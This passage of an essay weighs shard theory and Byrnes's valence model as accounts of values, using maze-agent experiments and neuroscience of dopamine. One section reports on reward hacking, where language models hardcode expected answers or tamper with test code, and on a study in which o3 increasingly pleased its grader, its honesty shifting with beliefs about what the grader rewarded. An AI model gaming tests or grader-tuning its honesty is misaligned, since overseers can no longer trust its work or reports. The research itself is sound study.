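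| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the 11 channels, cheese in the same place in both mazes | Most likely move at the fork changes in 11% of mazes |
| Replace the 11 channels, cheese in a different place | Most likely move at the fork changes in 40% of mazes |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
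| Add the corner vector | Agent more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | Agent no less likely to head for the corner |

Changing just one of the 32,768 activations could often send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze, though this didn't work for some places. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also have tracked it in ways that the researchers had not found. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies were at least partly separate.

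These results are better evidence that the network represented the cheese than that it contained a shard for wanting it. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese at that spot. Similarly, hiding the smoker's cigarettes would make her reach for them less often without changing her desire to smoke.

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a follow-up from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that learned a game in which it had to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, to open the locks between it and a gem. In a test maze without locks, where the keys were useless, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Shard theory would predict this if the agent carries out the behavior that past rewards strengthened without working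 out again what is useful.

But the same channels in the network responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, so no goal had its own set of channels. Adding a single number, 4.8, to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time. If this agent had a blue-key shard and a green-key shard, both used the same channels. The study covered one small network and one game, and the added numbers pushed the network outside its normal range, so brains and larger networks could well be different. Still, "shard" suggests a piece that someone could find and remove, and this network had no separate piece for each key.

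### Models that learned to please the grader

Language models have since provided a more direct test of Turner's claim about reward. By 2025 they were well known for cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. Many people took this as proof that reward was the target after all. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner replied that such a model has found an unintended solution to its task, which differs from wanting the reward signal itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

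A reader's comment on the post suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 have something like a shard for "solving the task", among others. It also suggested that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so tampering with the code that tests an answer can count as solving it.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had reasoned that an agent, like a child, would learn to care about other things long before it knew what reward was. He hadn't appreciated that a language model reads a lot about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also noted that researchers had no data on models that don't tamper with anything but choose actions because those actions earn reward.

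Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, supplied some. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader, which scores answers in training, rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The other copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often the copies used the compact style:

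grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the leadership prefers it

If the first copy used it in 70% of answers and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers also tested the grader's preferences against the user's, and the user's against the leadership's.

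The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other parties stayed close to zero. In another test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the team measured another model before and after training it to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 points to 86.

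These results count against the expectation that training will mostly attach a model's values to the task it is given. They don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The experiment also didn't offer o3 a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, and Turner defines a reward optimiser by that choice.

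A shard theorist can explain the results after the fact by saying that o3 developed a shard for satisfying graders. But this shows that the theory's success on the world test depends on an agent's history. A baby can't think about her reward circuits, so her first shards concern juice and faces. An agent that did think about reward early on could develop a reward shard, and the definition would count that shard as a value like any other.

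### The pull of a donut

Pope and Turner define a value as "a contextual influence on decision-making". If a donut in a bakery window draws someone inside, its pull counts as one of that person's values under this definition. Pope and Turner acknowledge that people don't normally talk this way, and they call it a "donut shard" instead.

They still think the definition captures something that a utility function misses, because values influence which plans a person considers and chooses, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. An agent that maximises a utility function searches for the outcome with the highest score, and such a search is good at finding outcomes that are scored too highly by mistake. If the agent were maximising its score for "my daughter is happy", it might settle on a drug that kept her smiling all day. The smoker doesn't search like that. Her concern for her daughter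 makes some plans occur to her, such as asking about the school play, and makes others unthinkable. This concern can guide her well without being a complete or consistent scoring system, because it never has to rank every possible future.

This is a good account of how values influence decisions, but people also use their values to judge things they can no longer affect. The smoker can look back on dinner and judge that she let her daughter down. Someone reading about a famine in the 1840s can judge that the relief came shamefully late. A defender could reply that forming a judgement is a mental action, so shards can influence it too. But treating every thought as a decision would make even more influences count as values.

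If values are influences on decisions that switch on in certain contexts, they include many habits that we wouldn't call values. Suppose a man moves house and, for the first few weeks, absent-mindedly drives to his old address after work. Leaving the office triggers a habit that years of arriving home have strengthened, and the habit influences where he goes. It fits the definition, but nobody would say that he values the old address.

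Pope and Turner could exclude the driver's habit, which involves no concept of an outcome, by counting only shards attached to such a concept. That would bring their definition closer to ordinary valuing, but it would also exclude most of their examples, since by their estimate most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. The restriction still wouldn't exclude the donut case, because a hungry person passing the bakery has a clear concept of the outcome.

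### When one shard supports another

The theory needs an account of endorsement to separate the donut from what a person cares about, and Pope and Turner describe endorsement as some shards bidding to keep others. A person with a world model can predict how their shards will change. The smoker's family shard can bid for throwing the cigarettes away because she expects more evenings at the table once the smoking shard has weakened. The same shard bids for habits that keep her close to her daughter. On this view, she endorses her love for her daughter because many of her shards support it, and rejects her craving because few do.

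This goes further than Sotala's account, in which feelings about concepts never favor or oppose one another. It also explains why people guard their values against change. Someone who has never tried heroin can refuse it because their present shards steer them away from becoming a person who would neglect everything else. *Shard Theory*, an introductory page that collects the main essays, suggests that large networks could contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. That might explain both weakness of will and why people's values change when they reflect on morality.

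Watson's objection to Frankfurt's desires about desires applies here too. A bid to keep or remove a shard is one more bid, and the smoking shard can make such bids itself, perhaps by bringing to mind an uncle who smoked until he was 92. If endorsement means only that the bids in favour outweigh the bids against, whether the smoker endorses her craving depends on when someone asks. At breakfast the bids to get rid of it would win, but after dinner the bids to keep it for another month might. Most people would say that her view at breakfast is the better guide to what she values, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that context.

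A shard's skill at planning is poor evidence that the person would stand by it, though shards that can plan might seem to deserve more weight because they can arrange a person's future instead of waiting for a trigger. They also tend to gain influence over time. If a health shard keeps someone away from sweet shops, the sweet shard gets fewer rewards and grows weaker. In the same way, an ambitious lawyer's career shard might fill his diary so thoroughly that he rarely has occasion to show tenderness towards his children, and the tenderness eventually fades. He might be horrified if someone showed him how this had happened.

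That horror also influences his decisions, so a shard theorist could say that he still has an opposing shard. Perhaps a person endorses what they would settle on if all their shards were active and they knew the relevant facts. This would give better answers about the smoker and the lawyer. It resembles Railton's appeal to a fully informed version of Lonnie, and it would move the definition away from influences that anyone could observe in a brain.

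### Values that hold across situations

The best everyday evidence for shard theory is how much people's choices vary with the situation. Most people would ruin a pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but far fewer would give up the price of the shoes to save a child overseas. According to shard theory, people learned to care about others through rewards that mostly came when those people were nearby, so the shard for caring about others is strongest when a child is in view.

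Pope and Turner explain inconsistency over time in a similar way. Some shoppers avoid the supermarket aisle with the sweets. On their account, the sight of sweets activates a shard that is barely active in the car park, and other shards, active earlier, can steer the shopper away from the aisle. An agent with one fixed ranking of sweets and health would have little reason to avoid it, since it could walk down the aisle and buy whatever it ranked higher. The same account fits a smoker who prefers a smoke-free evening the night before but changes her mind when a cigarette is within reach.

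These are retrodictions, explanations of facts that Pope and Turner already knew, and other theories explain them too. Economists, for example, explain changes of mind by supposing that people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Pope and Turner also concede that pigeons seem to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing a losing course because of the effort already spent on it. This fits poorly with their account of human biases, because a bias that people share with pigeons may have little to do with a rich world model or competing plans. However, pigeons also learn from rewards and could have acquired the bias that way.

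Shard theory explains inconsistency well, but this becomes a problem when it has to describe values. In ordinary speech, and in Schwartz's theory, values hold across situations. Being active only sometimes alone doesn't rule shards out, because a shard persists while inactive. The smoker's family shard still exists while the smoker is concentrating on a spreadsheet, just as dry sugar is still soluble. In this respect shards are steadier than Sotala's feelings, which can turn negative after an argument.

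Cases are harder when a person's influences differ between contexts and the person thinks they shouldn't. Someone who walks past a charity's appeal may say, on reflection, that a child's life matters equally wherever the child is. Shard theory describes this person as having a strong shard for nearby children and a weak one for distant children. The person would more likely say that they have one value and fail to live up to it. For this to be true under shard theory, the person would need a further shard for treating like cases alike, with authority over the other shards.

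*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), a review that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, argues that shard theory fits the way animals and people learn to respond to cues that came before rewards, but leaves out how people direct their attention from the top down, according to goals they hold in mind. A person may reach for a carton of juice, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. If they are on a diet, they may recall hearing that strict diets are bad for mental health and have a glass after all. The review argues that conscious thought connects experiences from different situations in this way and gradually makes them more coherent.

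Pope and Turner's theory can accommodate some of this, because a shard's context consists of whatever is active in the brain, including thoughts and memories. The thought of the colleague could activate a shard for being considerate. The review also acknowledges that conscious thought doesn't always control behavior, since nobody would struggle with a diet if it always did. Its objection is strongest for values that people acquire through instruction and culture, which need not have developed from rewards in any particular setting.

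### What would count as finding a shard

Critics have complained from the beginning that shard theory has no mathematical definition. A value function has a formula, so researchers can check whether a given network computes it. They have no comparable way to tell which of a network's computations belong to a particular shard, or how strongly that shard influences a decision. The lack of a definition also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour could come from some shard. Its defenders reply that a shard must trace back to past rewards in similar contexts, so it would count against the theory if people regularly felt strong pulls that nothing in their history had rewarded or prepared.

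Another complaint is that little of the theory is new. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple parts in the 1980s. Neuroscientists already think that when a lamprey, a primitive fish, chooses between tracking prey and fleeing a predator, regions of its brain send competing bids to the striatum, which selects the strongest. Many machine-learning researchers also assumed that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner answers that these researchers usually imagined only shallow rules, whereas shard theory describes how such rules combine to produce intelligence.

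Shard theory describes a baby's first reflexes in some detail, as well as adult shards that plan and bargain with each other, but it is weakest at explaining how the first turn into the second. Turner has agreed that the gap is substantial. It matters more here than the charge that the theory is unoriginal, because a definition of values doesn't have to be original. Without an account of that development, nobody can say when a set of responses to juice becomes something that a person values.

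To find out whether a machine valued its users' welfare, an engineer would have to find the right shard and distinguish it from one for appearing helpful. Mini and colleagues already knew they were looking for cheese when they found their 11 channels by looking at pictures of the activations.

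## Are values built out of valence?

Pope and Turner never explain how the brain adds up the bids of competing shards. In Byrnes's model, the brain settles every such competition with a single number, the valence of the person's current thought. Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), describes valence as the material from which the brain builds all desires, preferences and moral judgements. He compares it to the atoms in a bacterium. It would be hard to understand bacteria without knowing what atoms are, but that knowledge is only a small part of understanding them.

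Byrnes holds that a person's "values" are roughly what the person says they are, and that these can differ a good deal from what the person wants. He doesn't equate them with whatever has positive valence for that person.

### Keeping a thought or dropping it

Byrnes calls the part of the brain that proposes thoughts the Thought Generator. It contains the person's world model, so a thought can include things they see, remember or plan. Another part assigns the thought a valence, which determines whether it is kept or discarded. When someone lying in bed thinks "I'm going to get up", their world model can represent getting up and staying in bed equally well, so what they do depends on valence, not on a prediction.

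An imagined future leads to action in two steps. A man pictures himself eating a sandwich for dinner. The thought has positive valence but gives him nothing to do. Then he thinks of walking to Saul's and eating a sandwich there. This thought also has positive valence because it includes the sandwich, and he can act on it by standing up.

Thoughts about bad futures are harder to explain with valence. If the brain discards thoughts with negative valence, a mother who pictures her son running into the road should stop picturing it, but instead she takes his hand. Byrnes grants that there is a lot of truth in this objection, since people do avoid thinking about how their plans might fail. But he points out that they can often reframe a danger as a goal, such as getting the son safely across. He also says in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* that some unpleasant thoughts, such as anxious worries,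 stay in mind because of involuntary attention, which he treats as a separate mechanism. The model depends heavily on these two additions, because fearing for what they love is a large part of how people value it.

Valence belongs to a thought, not an activity. Someone with mixed feelings about the gym may find the thought "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and the thought "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" unappealing. So no single number measures how much this person wants to go.

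### The learned guess and the innate drives

Sometimes an innate drive sets a thought's valence directly. When the hungry man bites into his sandwich, circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem mark whatever he is thinking about as good. The rest of the time, the brain relies on a guess learned from the valence of similar thoughts in the past.

On the walk to Saul's, the man hasn't eaten yet, so no innate drive overrides his brain's guess that the thought of the sandwich deserves a positive valence. The brain uses that guess as the actual valence, which keeps him walking. Byrnes calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. At the first bite, an innate drive does override the guess, and the brain corrects it for next time. If the sandwich is disappointing, the thought of Saul's will be less appealing tomorrow.

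Byrnes warns against confusing innate drives with goals. A goal such as getting out of debt is made of concepts a person has to learn. The innate drive behind pain only produces negative valence in response to signals of injury, and over time the person comes to want to avoid pain. Byrnes thinks all valence comes from innate drives like this one, though often very indirectly.

Valence spreads from one thought to another through a form of learning related to TD learning. If opening Twitter has often led to a notification that somebody liked a post, the thought of opening Twitter takes on some of the notification's valence, just as the rat's estimate for the sound came from the food. In Byrnes's model, this can also happen entirely in someone's head. If one thought keeps leading to another, it gradually takes on the second thought's valence.

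Suppose the thought of the resolution has a valence of 4 and the thought of the cold, noisy gym has a valence of −2. Suppose also that each time the person switches from one thought to the other, the valence of the thought they leave moves a tenth of the way towards the valence of the new one. Switching from the resolution to the gym lowers the resolution's valence from 4 to 3.4. Switching back raises the gym's from −2 to about −1.5. After a month of switching back and forth, the resolution will have lost much of its appeal, and the gym will seem less unpleasant.

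That is a believable account of how enthusiasm fades. It also gives a reason not to equate values with valence. A woman who has spent a month worrying about the cost of her son's treatment may find the thought of him less pleasant without valuing him any less.

### Adding up a plan

Byrnes proposes that thoughts are made of pieces and that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its pieces:

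valence of the thought ≈ w1 v1 + w2 v2 + w3 v3 + ...

Each v is the valence of one piece, and each w is that piece's weight. The weight depends on how much attention the person gives the piece, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the thought of a teddy bear on your bed combines your valences for that bear, for teddy bears in general, for things on your bed and for fuzzy things.

Suppose the smoker is at dinner and thinks of going out to the balcony for a cigarette. Then her daughter says "wait, this is the best bit".

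| Piece of the thought | Valence | Weight before her daughter speaks | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taste and relief of smoking | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The cold balcony | −2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Missing the end of the story | −4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The whole thought | | 1.4 | −1.8 |

Before her daughter speaks, the total is 3 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.4, and she would get up. Afterwards it is 1.2 − 0.2 − 2.8 = −1.8, and she stays. The valences of the pieces are the same in both cases, and only her attention has shifted.

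Broad concepts such as "capitalism" or "religion" have valences too. Byrnes argues that these valences work as rules of thumb, not as judgements about anything in particular. The more a plan resembles something a person likes, the more they will want to carry it out. Byrnes likes "capitalism" and a friend of his dislikes it, yet they tend to agree about specific economic policies. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and this mostly offsets their different feelings about the word.

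Sotala's definition treats concepts with positive feelings attached as a person's values. A good argument against it is that a man can have a warm feeling about "family" that inclines him towards any plan involving relatives, and still have no view about whether to take in his widowed father.

### Enjoying the thought of something hateful

The additive model has trouble explaining pleasant thoughts about unpleasant things. Byrnes's example is a supporter of Israel who thinks "I will fight against Hamas". The more this person hates Hamas, the more appealing the thought becomes. The additive model implies the opposite, because the thought contains the concept of Hamas, which has a very negative valence for them. Thoughts such as "the war is about to end" and "the rumour is false" raise the same problem.

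Byrnes suggested that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a concept with its own positive valence. One reader objected that Byrnes was inventing concepts to fit the model and had given no reason to expect a suitable one in every case. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't justified the additive claim, but said that little else in the series depended on it.

In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage to apply the additive rule only to the learned guess. The actual valence usually equals the guess, but when an innate drive overrides the guess, the actual valence no longer follows the rule. Byrnes thinks people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat because innate social drives respond to it. For "I'm going to avoid the traffic", he suggests instead that people are mostly picturing a clear road, which is pleasant anyway. Others may switch between picturing the traffic and feeling relieved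 that it doesn't apply to them, and the relief probably involves innate drives. He isn't sure of the details, and he thinks publishing some of them could be dangerous.

The new version is an improvement because it specifies where the rule should fail, but it is still hard to test. Suppose an accountant is delighted to hear that the tax office has abolished a form she hates. Byrnes could say that she is picturing a free afternoon, or that her relief is an override. Either might be true, but an experimenter would need a way to find out what she was picturing and whether a drive had caused an override. Without one, those two explanations could be used to explain away almost any counterexample.

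### Values as what people say they are

Byrnes would find out someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer. That answer would be their values "more-or-less by definition", unless they were deliberately misleading him. He likes this definition because it matches how people around him use the word, and he suspects that the question has no deep answer.

Values defined this way tend to be admirable things like looking after one's family or making the world better. They may have very little influence on what a person does, in which case Byrnes would say the person's desires differ from their values.

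He explains the gap by pointing out that speaking is an action. When the smoker says "I'm going to quit", the thought she acts on is mainly about saying those words to someone. She is thinking about how they will sound, so her self-image is vivid, while the weeks of craving are far off. The additive model shows how much difference this could make.

| Piece of the thought | Valence | Weight when she says she will quit | Weight when she considers refusing the next cigarette |
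|---|---|---|---|
| Being a person who quits | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Her daughter's pleasure | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The craving | −6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The whole thought | | 3.3 | −2.9 |

She means the promise when she makes it, but then she breaks it. Byrnes stresses that completely sincere people can do this.

His definition requires slightly more than saying that you hold a value. If a man says he values being a good friend but is a bad one, Byrnes expects him to feel guilty, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If he did none of these things, Byrnes would conclude that he had been lying or confused about his values. The condition is reasonable but excludes very few people. Even a man who goes all year without thinking about his friends would meet it, because not thinking about the question is one of the reactions Byrnes lists.

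Huckleberry Finn is a harder case for Byrnes's definition, because he feels guilty when he doesn't turn Jim in. By that definition, his guilt confirms that he values the principle he fails to act on. The definition is also of little use for someone who can't say what they value. The smoker's mother, who has dementia, may be unable to name anything she values, but her nurses could still learn a lot about what matters to her.

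### Wanting not to want a cigarette

Byrnes explains how people come to reject their desires with his own example of a smoker. The thought of smoking right now sometimes has positive valence, so the person smokes. But he also wants to quit, and he notices that the urge keeps getting in the way, so the thought "I keep feeling this urge" acquires negative valence. Byrnes calls such an urge ego-dystonic, a psychiatric term for something that clashes with a person's self-image. A tendency that fits the self-image, such as being honest, is ego-syntonic.

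These thoughts about oneself can affect behaviour. If the smoker at our dinner table imagines the taste of the cigarette, she will probably go out to the balcony. If she sees herself from the outside, as a woman who can't sit through a meal with her family, she may stay. Byrnes expects both kinds of thought to occur to her at different times, and the outcome to depend partly on how strong each valence is.

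The model therefore distinguishes her craving from her love for her daughter, as the endorsement test requires. The thought of smoking appeals to her, but the thought of herself wanting to smoke repels her. The thought of her daughter and the thought of herself loving her daughter both appeal to her. Sotala's account could not capture this difference because it treated all her feelings about concepts alike.

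Still, her dislike of the craving is another valence, and it competes with the craving on the same terms. Byrnes says that wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down are made of "the same mind-stuff". Watson asked Frankfurt why a desire about a desire should have special authority, and Byrnes's model makes that question more pressing.

His explanation of the dislike also applies in both directions. If the smoker dislikes her craving because it is an obstacle to quitting, she should also dislike her wish to quit because it is an obstacle to enjoying a cigarette. Perhaps she sometimes does. But she would tell a friend that the craving is the one she wants to lose, and the conflict between the two desires doesn't explain why.

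Byrnes proposed an explanation in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He starts with an agent that has no special social drives. Wanting something mainly makes the agent more likely to get it. If the agent wants to smoke, wanting to smoke will usually also seem good to it, because it leads to smoking. Such an agent would mostly approve of its own desires.

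People differ, Byrnes argues, because of an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes you feel good when someone you like is paying attention to you and seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It also works when you only imagine their reaction. Because the drive responds to your own thoughts and plans, it can reward or punish desires as well as actions. Byrnes concludes that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols. Most other innate drives produce urges. The smoker disowns her craving because she is embarrassed by it and proud of her attempts to quit.

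This does explain why she takes one side against the other. Byrnes supports this explanation mostly with observations from everyday life, and the brain cells he thinks are responsible are still hypothetical. But many people will recognise the imagined audience from their own experience.

The audience can be someone who isn't in the room. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) describes a general and a saint who both feel proud when a crowd applauds them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified because he believes that a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers explains that the saint's brain evaluates the pride itself as bad, which is close to Byrnes's account of the smoker. If approval came only from the crowd, the saint should be as happy as the general. Byrnes can answer that the saint has someone else in mind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*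 (2026), he notes that people can care how they would appear to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character.

A harder case is a gay man who grows up in a town where everyone he admires despises homosexuality. He loves another man and wishes he didn't. On Byrnes's account, his love is an urge and his wish to be rid of it is the desire he endorses. Ten years later, in another city, he might say the love had always been his own and the shame had come from the town. Byrnes could say that the man's values had changed along with his friends, but the man would probably say that he had been wrong about his values and no longer was.

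Byrnes does describe a way for a desire to become endorsed without the audience's help. A girl might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children she looks up to do ("person-first"). Or she might love the films so much that the love gradually becomes part of her self-image ("desire-first"). The man's love could have become part of his self-image in the second way. This makes the account more realistic, but it explains only how a desire becomes part of someone's self-image, not why the man's self-image should determine what he values, particularly when other people's contempt has shaped it.

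The smoker's second valence is enough to predict which of her desires she will disown. It doesn't show that she is right to disown it, and Byrnes never claims that it does. He doubts that careful reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusion, or even lead one person to a single settled answer.

### Does "positive valence" only mean "the thought that won"?

Byrnes calls the link between positive valence and action almost a tautology. A critic could reply that if "positive valence" just means that a thought won out over other thoughts, then saying desires are built out of valence adds nothing to the fact that people act on some thoughts and not others. One reader asked Byrnes whether valence was like evolutionary fitness, a summary of how a competition turned out rather than a thing in its own right.

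Byrnes rejected the comparison. He thinks valence is a physical signal carried by particular nerve fibres. In very simple animals, he takes it to be roughly the combined firing of a group of dopamine neurons, though he would add many qualifications for mammals. He compares it to the motor neurons in the spinal cord. Many parts of the brain influence movement, but only through those neurons. Similarly, many systems contribute to valence, but the result is one signal that keeps or discards a thought. Byrnes uses the near-tautology to identify this signal, and he accepts that someone could deny the signal exists.

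So Byrnes's main claim isn't circular. If a signal keeps thoughts in mind, it should also have effects that don't follow from its definition. Byrnes predicts that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, because a person would discard nearly every plan, and that raising it would produce something like mania. He suggests that making every valence extreme would produce symptoms like those of narcissistic personality disorder. These predictions are loose, and psychiatrists had already described the conditions, but the predictions could turn out to be false.

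The charge is stronger against Byrnes's explanations of particular actions. When someone does something they dread, we can nearly always find a motive afterwards, such as morbid curiosity or wanting to prove they could do it. Unless we can measure the valence signal separately, saying that the thought of doing it had positive valence adds nothing to the fact that they did it.

### One signal or several?

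Even if the signal exists, philosophers disagree about what valence is. Carruthers holds that it represents how good or bad something is for an organism's fitness, much as a glance at a crowd gives an impression of its size without counting. In his example, someone gets violently sick after eating chicken salad and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks, and the negative valence represents chicken as harmful.

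If he is right, Byrnes's claim means that all wanting is built out of representations, which can be mistaken. If the sickness came from a virus and not from the chicken, the brain is wrong about the chicken. But the standard for such mistakes is biological fitness. Suppose a couple decide not to have children and are delighted with their decision. Their brains would seem to be misrepresenting the decision as good for their fitness, yet this gives them no reason to think they are mistaken about what they value.

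Carruthers's main opponents, the imperativists, think valence is a command. In *Valence*, Barlassina (2021) summarises a version he developed with Max Khan Hayward, in which a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Carruthers points out that if valence is also the basis of all decisions, people only act to get or avoid experiences. Combined with Byrnes's claim, this view would fail the world test. The smoker would be staying at the table for the experience of hearing her daughter, and she would have no reason to refuse a drug that gave her the same experience without a daughter. Manolo Martínez's version avoids this result because its commands are about things in the world, such as "Get more of this apple!".

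Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, defend both versions by asking what valence gives information about. In one example, a person chooses between an apple and a glass of water. When the person is hungry, the thought of the apple scores 5 for pleasantness and the thought of the water scores 1. When they are thirsty, the apple scores −1 and the water 10. Anyone who knows the scores can predict the choice. But they can learn little about the apple from a score of 5, because the score also depends on the person's hunger and, in realistic cases, on many other things, such as their attitude to risk. Martínez and Barlassina argue that a mental state that is more informative about behaviour than about the world is a command rather than a description.

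Their main experimental evidence is Mower's 1976 study of temperature. People who were too hot found cool things pleasant, while people who were too cold found them unpleasant. The pleasantness therefore carried almost no information about the outside temperature or the person's own. A defender of Carruthers could say that it represents whether the two temperatures together are good for the body. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "cool when you're hot or warm when you're cold" is a jumble of unrelated conditions, which scientists should avoid using in explanations. But both conditions help return the body to its normal temperature, and that is a single property that matters for survival. So the study doesn't rule out Carruthers's view.

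The command view fits Byrnes's model more naturally, because in that model positive valence directly keeps a thought going. Carruthers believes valence influences action only indirectly, through decisions and attention. He also thinks some urges don't depend on valence at all. When a hiker meets a bear, the brain's appraisal of the danger produces both the urge to run and the bad feeling, and neither causes the other. If Carruthers is right about such urges, Byrnes would have to limit his claim to deciding.

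Carruthers and Byrnes also disagree about why people stare at a gruesome accident. Carruthers says the sight holds their attention because its valence is so negative, and he uses the example against the view that negative valence means "Less of me!". The example also counts against Byrnes, since in his model negative valence should drive the thought out. Byrnes can appeal to involuntary attention again, but Carruthers explains the staring without a separate mechanism.

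Carruthers adds that largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence, so the two don't lie on one scale with zero in the middle, although people can still compare them. Byrnes's theory requires a single number that can be positive or negative. These claims are compatible if both networks feed into one later signal, and Byrnes does describe valence as the last step of a calculation that involves systems all over the brain.

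Carruthers and Byrnes may mean different things by "valence". For Carruthers, valence is what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant, so when an animal works for something it doesn't enjoy, he concludes that motivation can bypass valence. Byrnes would say that the animal's thought had positive valence, because he separates valence from pleasure and treats it as closer to wanting.

A 2026 conference paper, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, argues that researchers have been using the word "valence" for two things. One is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience, which depends partly on the sense involved. For example, most of the brain activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant tastes differs from the activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant sights. The other, which the paper calls value, is an abstract measure that the brain uses to compare options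 of different kinds. Both involve many of the same brain regions, which may be why people have confused them. We would also expect this overlap if they were a single thing, so it doesn't show whether they are distinct.

Byrnes could accept this division more easily than Carruthers could, because he already denies that valence is pleasure. He would then be claiming that all wanting is built out of decision value. But he would have to give up some of his evidence. He often asks readers to recognise valence in themselves by noticing how appealing a thought feels, and he believes that the brain receives a copy of the signal as a sensation. If feelings and decision values are different things, the feeling may be a poor guide. For example, the smoker dreads visiting her mother every Sunday but goes anyway. She could infer that the thought of going must have had positive valence because she goes,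 but not from how the thought felt.

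## Does the brain work the way these accounts need?

The smoker's choice to visit her mother instead of staying at home doesn't show that her brain scores both options on one scale and takes the higher. Sotala's value function and Byrnes's valence would both supply such scores, and Pope and Turner need at least some way for one shard to outweigh another. All three accounts also trace people's values to rewards, innate drives or both. Experiments on rats, monkeys and people support parts of these accounts and contradict others.

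### Dopamine and the TD error

The best-known evidence for a value signal comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a drop of juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the TD error follows the same pattern, as it did for the rat that heard a sound before its food.

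A brain that computes TD errors must also have value estimates, because the error is partly a difference between two of them. But even if dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that matches TD errors, that doesn't settle what dopamine does. Luke Coddington and colleagues studied nine mice that seemed to learn a policy directly. When they altered the mice's dopamine by roughly natural amounts during learning, the effects fitted a model in which dopamine sets how fast the animal learns. In the TD formula, dopamine would then be more like the step size α than the error that α multiplies.

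If that is right, the dopamine recordings are weaker evidence for a learned value function than they seemed. It would also affect Byrnes's account, which links valence to dopamine neurons. But one task in mice is a narrow basis for giving up the older account, and dopamine could play both roles.

### One scale for oranges and cars

Even if everyone agreed that the brain computes a TD error for juice, that wouldn't show that it puts juice, money and friendship on the same scale. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, thinks the brain very often does use a common scale. He calls his wider theory of human agency valuationism, and de Font-Reaulx summarises it as the claim that minds carry simple, non-conceptual representations of value. An animal could have these without any concept of value.

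Sripada calls the scale a common currency because it measures how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. Part of his evidence comes from brain imaging, which shows that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what people are offered. The same regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people will trade these things off against each other.

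He also asks how a brain could manage without a common scale. Suppose someone cares about ten kinds of good and stores a separate exchange rate for every pair. That takes 45 rates, and if one of the goods is a food that starts making them ill, nine rates have to change. With a common scale, they need ten scores and have to change only one.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute such scores but doubt that it usually does. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who needs to get across town will take the car, but neither has to score both options to choose. People also spend more time choosing between brands of tuna than the savings are worth. If the brain routinely valued time and money in the same units, they should find it easy to stop.

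Their target is the worth of a single reward, the r in the TD formula, not the value function V. But V is a sum of rewards, and rewards can't be added up without a common unit.

Much of the argument concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes where many neuroscientists think the brain represents economic value. In 1999 Tremblay and Schultz found neurons there that responded strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse and weakly to the same reward when the alternative was better. This looks more like the result of a comparison than a value that existed beforehand. Later studies found some neurons whose responses depended less on the alternatives, but according to Hayden and Niv most findings still show this dependence.

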